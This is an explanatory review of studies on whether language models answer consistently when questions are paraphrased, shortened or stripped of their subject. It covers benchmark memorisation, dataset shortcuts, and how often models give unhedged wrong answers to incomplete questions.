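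Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with a stricter filter that kept a paraphrase only if GPT-5 also judged its meaning to be the same. Human agreement rose to about 97.7%. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%, while GPT-3.5's stayed at about 12.7%. Altered meanings may therefore account for much of the low mismatch rate in the strongest models, but they can't explain the higher rates in weaker models.

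Two other studies had weaker checks. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues gave 34 models nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, each in its original wording and in five paraphrases by GPT-4o mini. Models gave at least two different answers to an average of 15–30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. They rarely gave three or four.

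The instruction to GPT-4o mini could itself have changed some questions. GPT-4o mini had to keep the meaning while avoiding negations, which is hard with a question such as "Which of these is not a mammal?" It also had to complete sentence fragments in a natural way. In HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, the tested model is given the beginning of a scene and must choose which of four endings comes next, so a paraphrase that added its own ending could spoil the question.

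Lunardi and colleagues left manual checks of the paraphrases to future work. As indirect evidence that the paraphrases were sound, they point out that the number of different answers rose steadily with each added paraphrase. But that number cannot fall as answers are added, and faulty paraphrases would also raise it.

They also found that consistency is a poor indicator of quality in weak models. Four of the weakest had identical scores on every benchmark, between 22% and 27%, probably because they chose the same option every time, which makes a model perfectly consistent but no more accurate than chance. Among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent. Paraphrasing lowered most models' accuracy somewhat but hardly changed their ranking.

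*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) reports larger losses on the science questions of ARC-Easy and the harder ARC-Challenge, with one paraphrase per question.

| Model answering | Questions | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Easy | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Challenge | 89% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | ARC-Easy | 84% | 74% |
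| Mistral 7B | ARC-Challenge | 75% | 69% |

The fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Each test has about 300 questions, so a fall of 6 points is a net loss of about 18 correct answers. That loss would be significant under McNemar's test unless more than about 80 verdicts had changed in either direction.

The quality of the paraphrases is a bigger worry. Each of the two small models rewrote the questions for the other. A program then checked that each paraphrase was not empty, differed from the original and was not much shorter, but it did not check the meaning. Navarro Carranza found paraphrases that had added or dropped information, but did not count how many there were. If a tenth of all the paraphrases had become unanswerable, that alone could produce most of the loss.

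### Would the answers have changed anyway?

None of these three studies reports a control that repeated the original wording. All three avoided random sampling, so the answers should vary little between runs. Kübler and colleagues found that 1.31% of verdicts changed in their repeat run. Five repeats at that rate would affect at most about 7% of questions, although the 1.31% leaves out switches from one wrong option to another. Variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain, on its own, the 15–30% that Lunardi and colleagues found, but it could explain much of the 3% mismatch rate that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had on GSM8K.

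Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, studied both kinds of variation in 16 models, this time with random sampling, to see whether agreement among a model's answers predicts that the answer is right. On their measure, 0.5 means agreement is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. On SimpleQA, repeating the same wording scored 0.792 and paraphrasing scored 0.773. Repetition scored slightly higher on all six of their benchmarks.

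Paraphrasing a question may often reveal the same thing as repeating it, which is whether the model has a firm answer. A model that has firmly learned a date will probably give it in any wording. If the model assigns two dates roughly equal probability, a synonym in the question or a random draw during sampling can change which one it gives.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that models' scores varied much more when an instruction was reworded than when it was repeated. The models look at images of a task being carried out and score its progress against the written instruction. On 300 pairs of image sequences and instructions, the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.52 across paraphrases and 0.09 across ten repeats of the same instruction. Because these models do a different job, the ratio may not apply to question answering, but studies of question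 answering could easily add the same control by repeating each question word for word.

People also sometimes change their answers when a question is reworded. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) cites a figure of about 85% for how often people's answers agree across paraphrases. Those questions were about values, and people may be more consistent on factual questions.

### Sixteen right answers out of sixteen

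*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) set a much stricter standard. It tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered each question six times. From these answers, the paper calculated the chance that a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, or 16 right answers in a row.

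The five best models scored 96–98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the 16-answer measure. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%.

That measure mixes repetition with rewording. For the five best models, average accuracy was 96.9% on a single try and 95.5% when they had to answer the same question correctly four times. It fell to 85.8% when they had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. Most of this last drop comes from requiring success on four questions instead of one. With four unrelated questions, each with a 95.5% chance of success, the chance of succeeding on all of them would be 0.955⁴, or 83%.

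The variants are not strict paraphrases either. They may rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout of a picture, which can change the correct answer. A model may fail a variant because that question is hard for it. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but did well on the other three questions. On average, about half of the shortfall on the 16-answer measure came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time.

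Errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers. The nine best models scored 83–97% on the 16-answer measure for text-only groups and 64–89% for groups with pictures. The questions were also unusual, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed at least once. People who tried the original questions once, without a calculator or other tools, got 90.8% right, so probably few of them would get 16 answers right in every group.

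### Choosing questions that are already unstable

Selection has an even stronger effect in *RoParQ*, a benchmark by Choi (2025). The benchmark starts with closed-book multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and maths. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote a paraphrase of every question. Llama 3.1 8B then answered the original and both paraphrases with the options in eight orders. A wording passed if all eight of its answers were right. Choi kept a question only if one or two of its three wordings passed.

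The final benchmark kept 3,134 of 13,068 general-knowledge questions (24%) and 7,140 of 18,542 maths questions (39%). By design, Llama 3.1 8B was inconsistent on all of them. Before the selection, it was inconsistent on only about a quarter of the general-knowledge questions, and its accuracy on general knowledge was 78.5% with the original wording, 77.0% with Gemini's rewording and 79.2% with Claude's.

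The rule can also select questions on which the wording made no difference. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of getting each answer right, whatever the wording, and its errors are independent. A wording then passes with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. The chance that one or two of the three wordings pass, but not all or none, is

1 − 0.66³ − 0.34³ ≈ 0.67

So two thirds of such questions would enter the benchmark as examples of sensitivity to paraphrasing, because one wrong answer out of 24 is enough to include a question. That wrong answer may be caused by the order of the options rather than by the paraphrasing.

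Choi measures consistency with a score called XParaCon. For each question, it takes the model's accuracy on the three wordings and calculates their standard deviation, a measure of how far apart they are. The score is

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

An average standard deviation of 25 percentage points gives a score of 2, and each further halving adds 1. The score does not measure whether the answers are right. On the maths questions, Mistral 7B scored 2.728 with an accuracy of 34.4%, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.924 with an accuracy of 73.8%. Llama 3.1 8B came last of ten models on both parts of the benchmark, which is partly unfair because the benchmark used questions it had already answered inconsistently.

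To make small models more consistent, Choi trained three of them to restate each question, paraphrase it and check that the same option was still correct. On general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B's consistency score rose from 2.186 to 2.629, meaning the average standard deviation fell from about 22 to 16 points. Its accuracy also rose slightly, from 78.1% to 79.8%. Without this training, the 70B version of Llama still had a higher consistency score, at 3.219.

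The gains for the other two models were smaller, at 0.19 for Mistral 7B and 0.07 for Qwen3 4B. On maths, Llama's score rose by 0.39 but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. Mistral became more accurate on maths but less consistent.

The selection may have inflated Llama's gain. Its starting score came from questions chosen because its answers to them had been inconsistent, so almost any change to the model would be likely to make some of those answers more consistent, even if it learned nothing about paraphrases from the training. In the final test, the trained models also got a prompt to paraphrase the question before answering, while the untrained models got an ordinary prompt. Giving the untrained models the same prompt, on questions chosen without regard to any model's answers, would show how much of the improvement came from the training.

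## Why can a model answer from only part of a question?

Deleting words from a question can remove information that a paraphrase would keep. If a model still answers correctly after a deletion, either it didn't need the missing words or something else made up for them. A tester can't determine which from accuracy alone. For example, a model might score 80% on shortened questions because it copes well with keywords, or because the test is easy to pass without reading the questions.

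### Five explanations and what they predict

A model might read a passage about Tesla and John Jacob Astor, get only the words "Tesla Astor money" as the question, and correctly answer "Colorado Springs experiments".

The remaining words may still determine the answer. The passage describes one thing that Tesla did with Astor's money, so a person could find the answer too. If this is why models succeed, they should do well on the shortened questions that people can answer and badly on the rest.

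The model may instead reconstruct the missing words and answer the full question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" If so, its wrong answers should fit the questions it reconstructs. For example, a model that reconstructs the question as "How much money did Astor give Tesla?" should answer "$100,000".

Another possibility is a shortcut in the dataset. If the answers are usually near the end of the passage, for example, a model can learn to look there and ignore the question. It should then still answer correctly when the shortened question makes no sense to people, as DrQA did with one-word questions in 2018. It should also succeed on newly written items that contain the same cue, and removing the cue should make it fail.

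The model may also have memorized the test item, since many test sets are public and its training data may have included them. This should help with old items but not with new ones of the same type. The model may even be able to continue an old item from its opening words.

Finally, the model may already know the fact. Tesla's biographers describe the Colorado Springs experiments, so the model may not need the passage to answer a question about them. Such knowledge helps with any question about those experiments, even a newly written one, but not with questions about invented people or events after the model's training. This is not a flaw in a closed-book test, which is meant to measure knowledge, but in a reading-comprehension test it can hide the damage that a deletion does.

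### Can models restore missing words?

Models restore text well when little of it is missing. Zou, Tong and Li (2026), in *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression*, deleted words from BBC news articles and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rebuild the originals. One of their methods deleted both common and rare words, including names. When it kept 90% of the text, the rebuilt versions contained 94% of the original mentions of people, places and other named things. That share fell to 72% when the method kept half the text, and to 27% when it kept a tenth.

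Most of the names in the half-length test had survived the deletion, and the model restored only about a third of the rest. It also made substitutions, such as "general Kennedy" for "general election", and 13% of the names in its versions had no match in the original. When two related methods deleted half the text, people judged that 47% and 58% of the facts were intact.

A filter that deletes only function words keeps the names, which should make a question easier to restore than these articles, but a question gives less context than a news story. The models in the experiment were also told to rebuild the text. A model that can do this on request may not do it before answering a shortened question.

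### Shortcuts in sentence pairs

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared shortcuts with memory in natural language inference, the task that MNLI tests. Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, which may follow from the premise, contradict it or do neither. For example, the hypothesis "The museum never opened" contradicts the premise "The museum opened in 1998". Because this task is not question answering, the percentages don't apply to shortened questions, but the researchers' controls could.

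Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in MNLI and often used negation in the contradictions, so a model can guess "contradiction" from the word "never" without reading the premise. For ANLI, annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models, which left fewer cues of this kind.

With all nouns deleted, the models that answered directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI. Size made little difference. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 kept 68% on MNLI and 14% on ANLI, and the 32-billion-parameter version kept 70% and 19%. Deleting determiners such as "the" left 91–95% of above-chance performance intact on both datasets.

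Shortcuts probably don't explain the whole contrast, because ANLI also seems to depend more on exact details. When the researchers deleted only the numbers, four models kept 96–98% of their performance on MNLI but 65–71% on ANLI. When the researchers removed the entire premise, six models kept 17–39% on MNLI and 15–37% on ANLI, so ANLI's hypotheses must still contain usable cues or state things the models already knew.

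### Checking whether the models had seen the items

MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have memorized it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways.

They hid one word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to guess it. In tasks with pairs of sentences, the model was right 43–70% of the time, mostly because it could copy the word from the other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35%, and ANLI's words were about as easy to guess as MNLI's.

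They also checked how much probability two models gave to the least expected words in each item, since a high probability can mean that a model has seen the text. For OLMo 3 32B, these probabilities were highest on the first two of ANLI's three parts, but it did badly on those parts when the nouns were removed.

Finally, they took 13-word sequences from the items and searched for them in a public collection of training text for OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3. They found the premises of 72% and 71% of the items in those two parts of ANLI, compared with 21% for MNLI. They found only 1–4% of the long hypotheses. The collection thus contained many of the Wikipedia passages used in ANLI but few of the test items.

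If the models answered shortened questions from memory, deletions should have hurt their performance less on items whose premises appeared in the training text. The researchers made 80 comparisons between such items and the others. Seven differences were statistically significant, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. The average difference was −0.8 points. However, a search for exact wording can't find reworded copies, and the training data of the commercial models is secret.

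### New items with and without cues

To rule out memorization, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026. Two other models wrote most of the hypotheses. They imitated MNLI's style in 168 items and avoided its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions, in another 148. The remaining 52 items paired sentences from older and newer versions of Wikipedia articles.

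The table shows retention as a percentage, first without nouns and then with only nouns and verbs left.

| Model | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cues avoided | Nouns and verbs only, MNLI style | Nouns and verbs only, cues avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
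| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

Without nouns, all eight models did better on the items in MNLI's style, and they kept about as much of their performance as they had on MNLI. Memory can't explain this, because none of them had seen the items. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, the advantage reversed in all seven models tested this way. That is the expected result if the models rely on shortcuts, since the deletion removes negations.

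A model that used no shortcut would show the same reversal, though, because "The museum never opened" becomes "museum opened" and no longer contradicts its premise. Among the new contradictions, 39% of those in MNLI's style contained a negation, while none of those that avoided the cues did. Deleting negations therefore changed the meaning of many more items in the MNLI-style group.

The reversal is also weak evidence about articles and prepositions, because the filter deleted adjectives and adverbs too, including "not" and "never", which it labels as adverbs. When the filter kept adjectives and adverbs, the four open-weight models' retention on MNLI rose from 30–38% to 68–77%.

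Better evidence for shortcuts comes from a simple program that learned to predict the verdict from the words of the hypothesis alone. It was right on 54.3% of MNLI's items, where guessing would give about 33%. When the nouns were removed from the new items in MNLI's style, the language models lost 11–28 fewer points on the items the program got right than on those it got wrong. The difference was statistically significant for seven of the eight models.

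On MNLI itself, this pattern was clear only for Qwen3.8-27B and the two OLMo models. GPT-4o showed the opposite when the nouns were removed, losing 9.2 points more on the items that the program got right than on the others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost less on the items that the program got right only when the premise was missing, and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference. These models may have used cues that the program couldn't detect, or they may have memorized parts of MNLI.

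Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, was an exception to the contrast between the datasets. When the nouns were removed, it kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. This result, based on raw accuracy on 400 items per task, is too little evidence to show that reasoning models in general behave differently.

When given complete sentences, the models scored 93–98% on the new items that avoided the cues, so they could make the inference without a shortcut, even if they used one when words were missing.

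### Answering without the passage

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested question answering with 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset that supplies evidence from research articles. They left the questions intact but either deleted words from the evidence or removed it completely.

Models tended to say "yes" when the evidence was damaged, so the researchers measured AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the chance that a model gives "yes" a higher score on a random question whose answer is yes than on a random one whose answer is no. A model that can't tell the two kinds of question apart gets 0.5.

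Without the evidence, five models kept 64–89% of their above-chance AUC. On MNLI, they kept only 26–51% without the premise. Removing the evidence lowered GPT-4o's AUC on BioASQ by just five points.

The wording of the questions doesn't seem to reveal the answers. A program that saw only the wording was right 64.5% of the time on recent test sets, slightly less than the 64.9% it would have scored by always answering "yes". The models also showed no sign of remembering the questions. There were too few yes/no questions to compare by year, but on BioASQ's questions with short factual answers, models that weren't given the evidence kept a similar share of their performance on questions older and newer than their training data. They most likely answered from biomedical facts they already knew.

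If shortening a passage barely lowers a model's accuracy, the tester should therefore also run the test without the passage. BoolQ probably needs this check too, since many of its questions are about well-known subjects.

Questions about recent facts are another control. In *OKBench* (2025), models of every size were far from perfect on new facts when they relied on memory, but even models with 4–7 billion parameters could answer correctly when given the right passage.

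Researchers can also limit what a model learns during training. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on text that lacked clues about particular people, places and things. These models used supplied evidence better than ordinary models did, improving F1 by up to 7.8 points on a fact-checking test. Prior knowledge may therefore interfere with a model's use of a passage, as well as let it answer without one.

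### Multiple-choice tests without the question

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models using only the answer options from ARC, MMLU and a harder graduate-level test. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. When models were given the question, reasoning before answering improved accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and test, but it did so in only 15 without the question.

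The researchers then read 180 written explanations from three models. In some, the model relied on trivial cues, for example by choosing 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false options, noticed what several had in common or guessed the missing question.

On ARC, when a model guessed the question and then chose the right option, its guess matched the meaning of the original in 83% of cases, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option. This fits the idea that models sometimes reconstruct the question and then answer it. But a model could also pick the right option for some other reason and then write a question to fit it, which will often be close to the original. No guess repeated the original word for word, though this doesn't rule out that the model remembered the item.

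One item shows how to test directly for a shortcut. The question, which was hidden from the model, asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because the other three options belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the glass bottle.

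*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) automates this distinction. If models choose the right option without seeing the question but can't guess what the question was, the program marks the item as having a shortcut. Its judgments of whether a guess matched the original question agreed with people's in 82% of cases. The program also searches the web for copies of test items, and it found copies of 47% of the items in TruthfulQA, one of the sets that Faghih and colleagues paraphrased. A copy on the web makes contamination possible, but it doesn't show that a particular model trained on it.

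### Can a model rebuild a hidden question from memory?

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 12 recent models only the answer options from 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to write the missing questions. A judge model accepted 26.8% of Qwen 3.7 Plus's attempts, 25.9% of GPT-5.6 Luna's and 9.3% of Llama 3.1 8B's.

To be accepted, an attempt only had to test the same knowledge as the original question, and accepted attempts contained an average of 18.5% of the original's words. A doctor could do something similar by reading four diagnoses and imagining a patient, so we can't use the rates to tell memory from inference.

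On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could rebuild and 81.0% of the others. Some of this gap may arise because easier questions are also easier to rebuild. Even if memory caused the whole gap, it would have raised the average score by only about 1.3 points, from 81.0% to 82.3%.

Average accuracy fell much further, from 82.3% to 50.9%, when the researchers kept the questions but removed the options. A multiple-choice test may therefore understate the harm of shortening a question that someone types into a chatbot, where there are no options.

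Counting successful guesses can also overstate how much a model has memorised. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, hid a word or a wrong option in 513 MMLU questions and asked six models to restore it. They counted a question as memorised if the model guessed the hidden word, or at least half the words of the hidden option, and concluded that the models had memorised 72.5% of the questions. But a model can often guess the missing words from context, as Qwen3.8-27B did when it copied hidden words from the other sentence.

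### Completing a problem from its first part

Reproducing a long missing passage exactly is much better evidence of memory. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, showed models the first part of a maths problem and checked whether they completed it word for word. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and then gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different problem.

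The table shows how often two models completed a problem exactly after seeing its first 60%. AMC and AIME are American maths competitions.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, but to only 2.0% of those from the newer LiveMathBench. Good guessing can't explain such a large difference, so the model must have learned many of the MATH-500 problems during training. A benchmark's age alone doesn't determine whether a model has learned its problems, since MinervaMath dates from 2022 and the model could complete almost none of it.

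Some endings are easy to predict, so a test has to remove enough of each question. When Wu and colleagues showed two models 80% of each LiveMathBench problem, each model completed 5% of the problems. A model can also answer an incomplete problem correctly by luck, because the scoring program compared only the final number.

If a model can fill in the missing part of a problem, that shows it has memorised the problem, but not how much it relies on memory when given the whole problem. A training experiment suggests that it can rely on memory a lot. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, whether or not its answers were right, raised its accuracy on MATH-500 but did not reliably improve its accuracy on newly generated arithmetic problems. The researchers conclude that the training had made it easier for the model to retrieve memorised solutions.

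Checking whether a model can complete an old question word for word can help to explain its results on shortened questions. If it can, its success with a few keywords from that question may be weak evidence of how it would handle a new one.

### When the passage contradicts memory

Memory seems to matter less when the text given to a model contains all the information it needs. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about each of 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme. They made ten fictitious versions of each text with new names, numbers and dates, while keeping the sums and the order of events consistent. The replacements changed the answers to many questions, so a model that answered from memory would get those wrong.

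Overall accuracy fell by 1.3 to 5.3 points in the nine models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, dropped from 95.7% to 92.3%. The losses were larger, 6.5 to 8.1 points, on questions that required reasoning and had a new answer. Familiar content therefore helped the models.

But when the models got one of these reasoning questions wrong, they gave the original, remembered fact in only 1.0–3.2% of cases. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, that was six or seven of 325 wrong answers. The experiment doesn't show why familiar names help, though they may be easier for a model to keep track of than invented ones.

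The low rate is less surprising because the researchers had also replaced the names in the questions. A question about an invented space programme is unlikely to prompt a model to recall a date from Apollo. Passages that mix real and invented details are harder. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose towards half, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced, which suggests that the remaining real names had prompted the models to use memorised facts.

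These results are compatible with the findings on MATH-500. Part of each MATH-500 problem was missing and memory was the best way to fill the gap, whereas the altered Wikipedia texts contained the facts the models needed. A shortened question with an intact passage falls between these two cases. Asking shortened questions about fictitious passages would show whether models rely more on memory when the question contains less information.

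### Matching controls to explanations

Several explanations can apply to the same test, or even the same answer, so a tester may need more than one of these controls.

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining words determine the answer | Show people only the shortened question | The model succeeds on the questions that people can answer and fails on the rest |
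| The model reconstructs the missing words | Ask the model to write out the full question in a separate conversation | Wrong answers fit wrong reconstructions |
| The dataset contains a shortcut | Withhold the question, then write new items with and without the suspected cue | Accuracy stays above chance without the question and falls when the cue is gone |
| The model remembers the test item | Show only the first part of old and new items | The model completes old items word for word but not new ones |
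| The model knows the fact without the passage | Withhold the passage, then ask about recent or invented facts | Accuracy without the passage stays high on familiar facts but falls on recent or invented ones |

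## Do incomplete questions lead to confident wrong answers?

They often do. When researchers removed the person or thing a question was about, five models asked for clarification about a third of the time and answered the rest. About half of those answers didn't match the expected one, and most of the mismatched answers showed no sign of doubt. But the models also gave many wrong answers to complete questions without showing doubt, and some answers counted as wrong may have been true.

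### Questions without their subject

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) took 142 factual questions from existing benchmarks and wrote a second version of each that didn't identify the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They registered their predictions and analysis plan before scoring any answers, so they couldn't fit the predictions to the results.

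The test used five models that anyone can download: gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered both versions of every question at temperature 0, with an instruction to be accurate and concise. The table combines the results of all five.

| Outcome | Complete question | Referent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 425 (59.9%) | 226 (31.8%) |
| Wrong | 273 (38.5%) | 245 (34.5%) |
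| Asked for clarification or gave no answer | 12 (1.7%) | 239 (33.7%) |
| Total | 710 | 710 |

When questions were incomplete, wrong answers fell slightly as a share of all questions, from 38.5% to 34.5%. But selective risk, the error rate among the questions a model answered, rose from 39.1% (273 of 698) to 52.0% (245 of 471). The two measures moved in opposite directions because the models answered far fewer of the incomplete questions, giving 28 fewer wrong answers but 199 fewer right ones.

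Selective risk, the share of a model's answers that are wrong, helps a user judge whether to trust an answer they have received. Estimating how many wrong answers a chatbot will produce requires the share of all questions that it answers wrongly. A model can achieve a low selective risk by answering almost no questions, so testers should also report how many it answered.

Selective risk can also change because a model answers a different mix of easy and hard questions. To rule this out, Sadi and colleagues looked at the 469 cases in which a model answered both versions. In 97 cases the model was right only on the complete question, and in 20 it was right only on the incomplete one. The published counts imply that the error rate in these 469 cases rose from about 36% to 52%, a larger increase than in the overall figures. The flip rate was about 32%.

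The researchers planned to repeat some questions word for word but did not. Still, verdicts changed in 117 of 469 cases (about 25%), far more than the 1.31% that Kübler and colleagues found when they ran the same test twice.

Selective risk rose in every model, but by very different amounts. It went from 41.7% to 60.0% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 40.7% to 43.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. The models asked for clarification at similar rates, on 32–36% of incomplete questions.

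One registered prediction was that incomplete specialist questions would have an error rate at least 15 points higher than complete general ones. The gap was 38 points (67.2% against 28.9%), but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the two groups differ in subject matter as well as wording. With complete and incomplete versions combined, specialist questions had an error rate 23 points higher than general ones.

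### What counted as a wrong answer

Sadi and colleagues marked both versions of a question against the same answer. For the question about the chief, that answer is Apache. A model that took "this chief" to mean Sitting Bull and answered "Lakota" would be marked wrong, even though Sitting Bull was Lakota. Correct answers to complete questions can also be marked wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that the list of accepted answers may be incomplete, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the model hallucinated.

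The 52.0% is therefore the rate at which models missed the answer the question's author had in mind. The rate of false statements could be lower. The 226 right answers are also hard to interpret, since nothing in "Of which tribe was this chief?" identifies Geronimo. A model might have picked the most famous chief or remembered the benchmark question. In other items, the remaining words may have narrowed down the answer.

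The results also depend on a correction the researchers made after scoring. The two raters had counted most requests for clarification, such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to", as wrong answers. The researchers then reviewed 468 replies with the help of an AI system and changed 247 labels to abstentions. Of these, 238 were for replies to incomplete questions, and they make up all but one of the 239 abstentions in the table for such questions. Under the original labels, as many as 68% of the replies to incomplete questions would have counted as wrong.

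The correction follows the registered rules, and the released data lists every changed label. The correction also shows that raters can agree and still be wrong. The raters agreed on 92.5% of the factual answers that both scored, but they made the same mistake on all 19 requests for clarification in that group.

Fourteen of the questions refer to answer options that the models never saw, so even the complete versions were unanswerable. Selective risk still rose from 34.1% to 48.8% without these questions, so they don't explain the increase.

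The experiment can't show how models handle ordinary keyword questions, such as "Which tribe Geronimo chief", which lose grammar but usually still name who or what they are about. The word "this" in "Of which tribe was this chief?" also makes it obvious that something is missing. Models might ask for clarification less often about "when was Roosevelt born", which looks complete but could refer to Theodore or Franklin.

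### Did the models sound unsure?

The raters sorted answers into three levels of certainty. Hedged answers contained phrases like "I think" or "might". Assertive ones contained words like "definitely". The middle level covered plain statements and answers with words like "likely" or "generally".

No hedge appeared in 75.3% of the wrong answers. Only 2.1% were assertive, so most of these "confident" errors were plain statements or had a mild qualifier. The instruction to be concise may have made hedging less common.

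Removing the referent made little difference to how often the models hedged their wrong answers. They hedged 22.3% of them when the question was complete and 27.3% when it was incomplete, a gap that could be due to chance. The share of right answers they hedged rose from 8.2% to 16.4%.

A hedge was still a weak sign that an answer was wrong. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% of the others. Sadi and colleagues used AUROC (the same measure as the AUC in the biomedical test) to measure how well the wording separated right answers from wrong ones. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. The models scored 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

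The score is low because most pairs are ties. The models hedged 24.7% of all wrong answers and 11.1% of all right ones. If we treat plain and assertive answers as the same, only the wrong answer is hedged in about 22% of pairs, only the right one is hedged in 8%, and the other 70% are ties. Counting each tie as half gives a score of 0.22 + 0.35 = 0.57, and separating assertive answers from plain ones lowers it slightly.

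Models could also have warned people by saying who or what they assumed the question was about, as in "If you mean Geronimo, Apache". A text search found that only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions (5.7%) did this or mentioned the missing context.

### Three measures of confidence

Hedging is only one sign of how confident a model is. If someone types "when was Roosevelt born", a model that replies "probably 1882" is hedging, while one that replies "1882, and I'm 90% sure" is stating its confidence. A third measure is token probability, the probability the model computes for the words of its answer, which the person asking normally doesn't see. These measures can differ. For example, a model can write a plain "1882" after giving that answer a probability of only 40%.

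Sadi and colleagues measured only hedging. They didn't ask the models to give their confidence as a percentage, and the service they used returned no token probabilities, so their results don't show whether either measure would have fallen when the referent was missing. In 2018, DrQA's computed confidence stayed high on nonsensical questions, but DrQA was a much simpler model that always had a passage to read.

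A low token probability can have two different causes. Asked when President Roosevelt was born, a model that can correctly give both Roosevelts' birth years may assign each a probability of 50% because the question doesn't specify which man. Another model may reliably interpret the question as being about Franklin but split its probability between 1882 and 1884. The first model should ask which Roosevelt, while the second should look up the year or say that it doesn't know.

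A fair test would record the model's stated confidence and token probability for three versions of each question: the complete one, one without function words, and one without the referent. Ideally, both measures would stay about the same when only redundant grammar is missing and fall when the question no longer has a single answer. They need not fall far if nearly everyone who types the shorter question means the same thing.

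### Vague questions in existing datasets

Two other studies looked on a larger scale for a link between vague questions and errors. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) analysed 369,837 questions. They call these "real-world queries", but the questions come from 13 question-answering datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, TriviaQA and BoolQ. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about what people type into chatbots.

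GPT-4o judged whether each question had certain features, such as negation or a lack of specific detail, and answered six paraphrases of it. An automatic score, based mainly on another model's judgment, determined which answers counted as hallucinations. A question was "risky" if at least four of its six answers counted as hallucinations.

Lack of specificity had the strongest link to higher risk of any feature. The odds that a vague question fell into a higher risk category were 2.38 times those for a more specific one. Watson and colleagues then weighted the data to make the two groups more alike in their other features and source datasets. Vague questions were still about 21 percentage points more likely to be risky.

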